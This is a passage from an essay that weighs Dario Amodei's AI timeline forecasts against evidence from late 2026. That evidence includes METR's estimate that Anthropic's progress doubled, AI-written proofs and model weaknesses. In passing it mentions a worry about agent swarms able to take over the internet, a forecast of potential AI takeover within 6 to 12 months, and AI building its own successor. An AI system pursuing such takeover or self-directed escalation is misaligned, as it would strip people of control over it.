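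At the end of November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that "everything is happening faster" and that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". He also revealed a delay in training Anthropic's next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days.

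In 2023 Amodei had named a deliberate slowdown as the main thing that could delay human-level AI, so his own proposals are now relevant to his forecast. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous point. On that assumption, the waits add up to 12 weeks, or a little over four months with the training delay. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The voluntary steps would therefore barely change the estimate, while the proposed law could delay powerful AI past January 2028 even if Amodei is right about everything else.

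### Does he gain from short forecasts?

An AI company looks more valuable if its product is about to outperform Nobel Prize winners, and Quartz read the January essay partly as a "positioning statement". Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors of a $30 trillion market. Karpf added in a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

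Several points count in his favour. He held these views before he had a company to promote. He told Patel that he wrote down his scaling hypothesis in 2017, and that in 2019 he thought it had about an even chance of working. His forecasts also come with warnings that invite regulation, and in June he proposed that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models. In the Bloomberg interview he said that withholding the Mythos model because of its hacking ability had hurt Anthropic commercially, and that cutting off access from China had cost the company several hundred million dollars. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the charge that he stirs up fear to protect his market position, and saw him as someone who feels obliged to describe what is coming.

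The apparent costs are not always real, though. Parekh cited a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the November slowdown. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing.

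Amodei is probably sincere, but his sincerity is weaker evidence for his forecast than his defenders think. The people who start AI companies are the ones who expect powerful AI soon, so the heads of those companies would tend towards short forecasts even if they were all honest. His interest in the outcome is a reason to give little weight to what he says he can feel from inside Anthropic, but not to ignore the parts of his case that outsiders can measure.

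### His forecasts and their implied dates

Amodei has also misremembered his own forecasts. He told Patel that *Machines of Loving Grace* had said powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", but the essay gave 2026 only as the earliest date. He presented that date as a best guess, as Anthropic's website did in March 2025.

The January 2026 estimate, though later than the 2024 essay's earliest date, covers the same period as his Davos forecast of January 2025. In those twelve months "two or three years" became "one to two", as it should if a forecast holds steady. During 2026 the dates slipped a little: the middle of the range was July 2027 in January and December 2027 in June. Leaving aside the statements that Anthropic made as a company, his forecasts were:

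| Made | Where | What he expected | How he put it | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | First Patel interview | AI that seems like a well-educated person for an hour | Could happen in two or three years | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, or much longer | 2026 onwards |
| November 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | Powerful AI | The trend points to 2026 or 2027; a mild delay is most likely | Somewhat after 2026–2027 |
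| January 2025 | Davos | AI better than almost all people at almost everything | Relatively confident of two or three years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| January 2025 | *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | The same | Most likely in 2026–2027 | January 2026 to December 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI | Could be one to two years, or considerably more | January 2027 to January 2028 |
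| January 2026 | The same essay | AI that builds its successor alone | May be only one to two years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| February 2026 | Patel | Powerful AI | 50/50 for one to two years, maybe one to three | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029 |
| February 2026 | Patel | Powerful AI | 90% or more within ten years | By February 2036 |
| February 2026 | Patel | Coding from end to end | One or two years | February 2027 to February 2028 |
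| February 2026 | Patel | Trillions of dollars in AI revenue | Hard to see it not happening before 2030 | By the end of 2029 |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Powerful AI | Likely if scaling continues a year or two longer | June 2027 to June 2028 |
| September 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | A swarm of agents able to take over the internet | A worry for 6–12 months' time | March to September 2027 |

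## How his forecasts stand in December 2026

It is too early to judge most of Amodei's dated forecasts. The one-to-two-year window in his January estimate starts in January 2027, and the 2026 to 2027 window in his DeepSeek essay has a year left. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives only an earliest date, "as early as 2026", so that forecast can hardly be proved wrong. Two forecasts can be assessed now: a 2023 forecast about conversation and a March 2025 forecast about computer code.

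Amodei's forecast that AI could pass for a well-educated person in an hour-long conversation by August 2026 came true, and Patel agreed in February that such AI had already arrived. Patel was still disappointed, because he had expected it to automate much more work. His disappointment doesn't count against the forecast, because Amodei had warned him in 2023 that such a system might not automate that much.

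### The code forecast

Amodei's forecast about code went worse. In March 2025 he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months," referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote "essentially all" of it, though programmers would still have to decide what a program was for and how to design it. So he expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and thought it might be writing nearly all of it by March 2026.

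He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. After the six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. Claude's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but the shortfall is too large for errors in the exact figures to matter much.

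In October 2025, Greenblatt checked the more charitable reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Amodei had just told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked again, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams" and "not uniformly". Greenblatt concluded from this and from private conversations with staff that only a minority of teams had reached 90%, and that AI wrote more like 50% of the lines that engineers across the company merged into shared code. Counting single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would interpret the forecast that way. Greenblatt guessed that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026.

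That guess looks about right. Axios was already using the 90% figure in January 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that Boris Cherny had written no code himself for over two months. Anthropic gave a more official number in a securities filing that October, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Even on the charitable reading, Amodei was probably three to nine months late. "Over 90%" a year and a half after the forecast also falls short of "essentially all", though he had said only that this "may" happen.

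In February 2026 he told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that it was "actually a very weak criterion". He said people had taken his forecast about lines of code to mean that firms would need 90% fewer engineers. He placed several stages between the two, such as AI doing 90% and then 100% of an engineer's whole tasks, including testing and setting up computers.

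He is right that the measure is weak. Greenblatt agreed, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. He guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. According to Anthropic's filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, a far larger rise than anyone has found in the company's rate of progress. But a weak measure should be easy to meet on time. Amodei's failure to admit the miss bothered Greenblatt more than the miss itself, and he worried that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit a mistake about powerful AI.

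### A test written in advance

Greenblatt's longer post for Redwood Research, from November 2025, is more useful for judging the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, because he wrote down what 2026 would look like if it were on course. He assumed that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027 and worked backwards. For the stages in between he borrowed from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and squeezed its timeline to about 60% of its length. He tracked research engineers, the people who write and run the code for AI research:

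| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI replaces nearly all their work | Nearly everything |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower than this. He thought December 2026 would look like March in the table, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks nearly a day long. By early 2027, he expected engineers to be about twice as fast and AI to complete tasks a full working day long.

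He had several reasons for doubt besides the time-horizon trend. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all professionals. He expected full automation to require many awkward skills that most tasks don't need. He also thought powerful AI might still be one to four years away after AI had automated engineering.

Models soon exceeded Greenblatt's expectations on software. On May 8, 2026, METR added both Claude Mythos Preview and its warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. That suggests the model was near or past a level that Greenblatt's trend would have reached only in December. He had changed his mind by about April, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why. He raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to a little under 30%. He also expected time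 horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check.

### Twice as fast at what?

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Greenblatt's forecast of "twice as fast" was about the speed of engineers, which is only one input to how quickly models improve, so the two figures are not directly comparable. He had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

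That is close to METR's estimate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's conversion, that means engineers were working roughly ten times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar number with a different calculation. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the methods that make good use of that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter about equally, researchers have to speed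 up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace requires a larger speedup, maybe ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

If these inferences are right, Anthropic was ahead of the table's September row on speed. It has not reached the December row, however, because its engineers still direct and review Claude's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He will probably be right that powerful AI does not arrive by early 2027, but he expected much slower progress in 2026 than actually occurred.

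METR's estimate of a doubling is uncertain, although its staff spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by 1.3, which would make Greenblatt's forecast for the year about right.

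Outsiders can't settle whether Amodei's estimate is on track, because Anthropic has withheld much of the relevant evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help competitors. METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not carry over to messier work. AP (2026) left that limit out of its opening summary, which said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

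### The definition against the models of late 2026

The best evidence that powerful AI is close comes from mathematics. Amodei's definition includes proving unsolved theorems, and in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*). The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

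No human mathematician has a record like that, so AI meets the Nobel standard in this field. But proofs are the clearest case of a verifiable task, so success in mathematics is much weaker evidence of AI's ability to do biology or write novels.

The models can also do very large software projects. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who led most of the work thought it would once have taken a team a year or two. These projects come close to the tasks lasting days or weeks in Amodei's definition of powerful AI. But a rewrite starts from a program that already works, so the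 engineer can test the new version against the old one. Amodei's definition requires a system that can write difficult software from scratch and work alone.

The models are furthest from meeting the part of the definition that requires them to beat the best people at all remote work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Tasks from one organisation are a small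 sample, but matching its ordinary staff is much easier than beating the best people alive.

Vision is another weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if they got it right on every repeated try and close variant. Misperceived images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The questions were deliberately chosen to be hard for AI, so these rates overstate how often it fails in ordinary use. Still, an assistant that occasionally misreads a chart needs someone to check its work, and powerful AI should not need such checking.

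AI also seems to fall short of the speed in Amodei's definition, which is 10 to 100 times that of humans. According to METR's results page, AI agents are "several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete, and GitHub's rebuild took a third to a seventh of the estimated time. Copies can already work together, as they did in the OpenAI swarm that alarmed him in September. The ability to use robots and laboratory equipment is the easiest requirement to consider met, because he didn't specify how skilled the AI must be.

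### How far the feedback loop has gone

METR's estimate for the autumn implies that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by about 70%, compared with the 20 to 30% that Amodei guessed in June. He and METR were not measuring exactly the same thing, but such a steep rise is plausible given how quickly Anthropic handed work to Claude. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the 26% figure is doubtful, though the increase is easier to believe.

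Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra describes it as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

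The loop in which AI helps to build better AI may be weaker than it looks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments probably did contribute. That would matter for the forecast because part of the acceleration would then depend on companies continuing to pay for more computers, rather than on AI helping to build its successor. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

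The feedback loop, in which AI helps build the next AI, was the less certain of the two reasons Amodei gave in January, and he had little evidence for it then. It is now better supported than almost any other part of his case. His estimate that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its successor on its own looks more likely to come true than his estimate for powerful AI, which must also master fields outside AI research.

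### Other people's forecasts

METR's findings changed many forecasters' minds. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had been shortening its forecasts all year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Patel, who had doubted Amodei's dates in February, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that the advances in mathematics were a major reason for his own change of mind. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait and defended that view in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The longest forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Each has a different milestone in mind:

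| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI researchers good enough to replace all the human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November | AI that matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | November | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
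| Erdil | November | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April and May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century |

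The milestone closest to powerful AI is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues give it about the same odds by the end of 2027 as Amodei gave powerful AI in February, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Greenblatt and Mowshowitz had both thought that date very unlikely. Less than three months earlier, however, Lifland's group had given a speedup as large as METR's a chance of under 4%. Having moved this far on one heavily redacted assessment, the group could move back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is about danger, not about when AI will match Amodei's definition.

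The institute's panel answered before the summer's acceleration, so its forecasts may already be out of date. Its milestone requires performance at the 90th percentile, which is easier than matching the best person alive, but a single occupation where AI lags is enough to delay the date. Erdil, by contrast, gave his odds three weeks after METR's assessment, so he can't have missed the news.

These forecasters disagree most about how quickly an AI that is superhuman at AI research would become superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment has no bearing on this. People with long timelines think that step needs things faster AI research can't supply by itself, such as data from other fields. Amodei has a similar doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, and gave it a 5% chance of proving right over ten years. The chance should be much higher over one or two years,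 because there would be so little time to collect the data.
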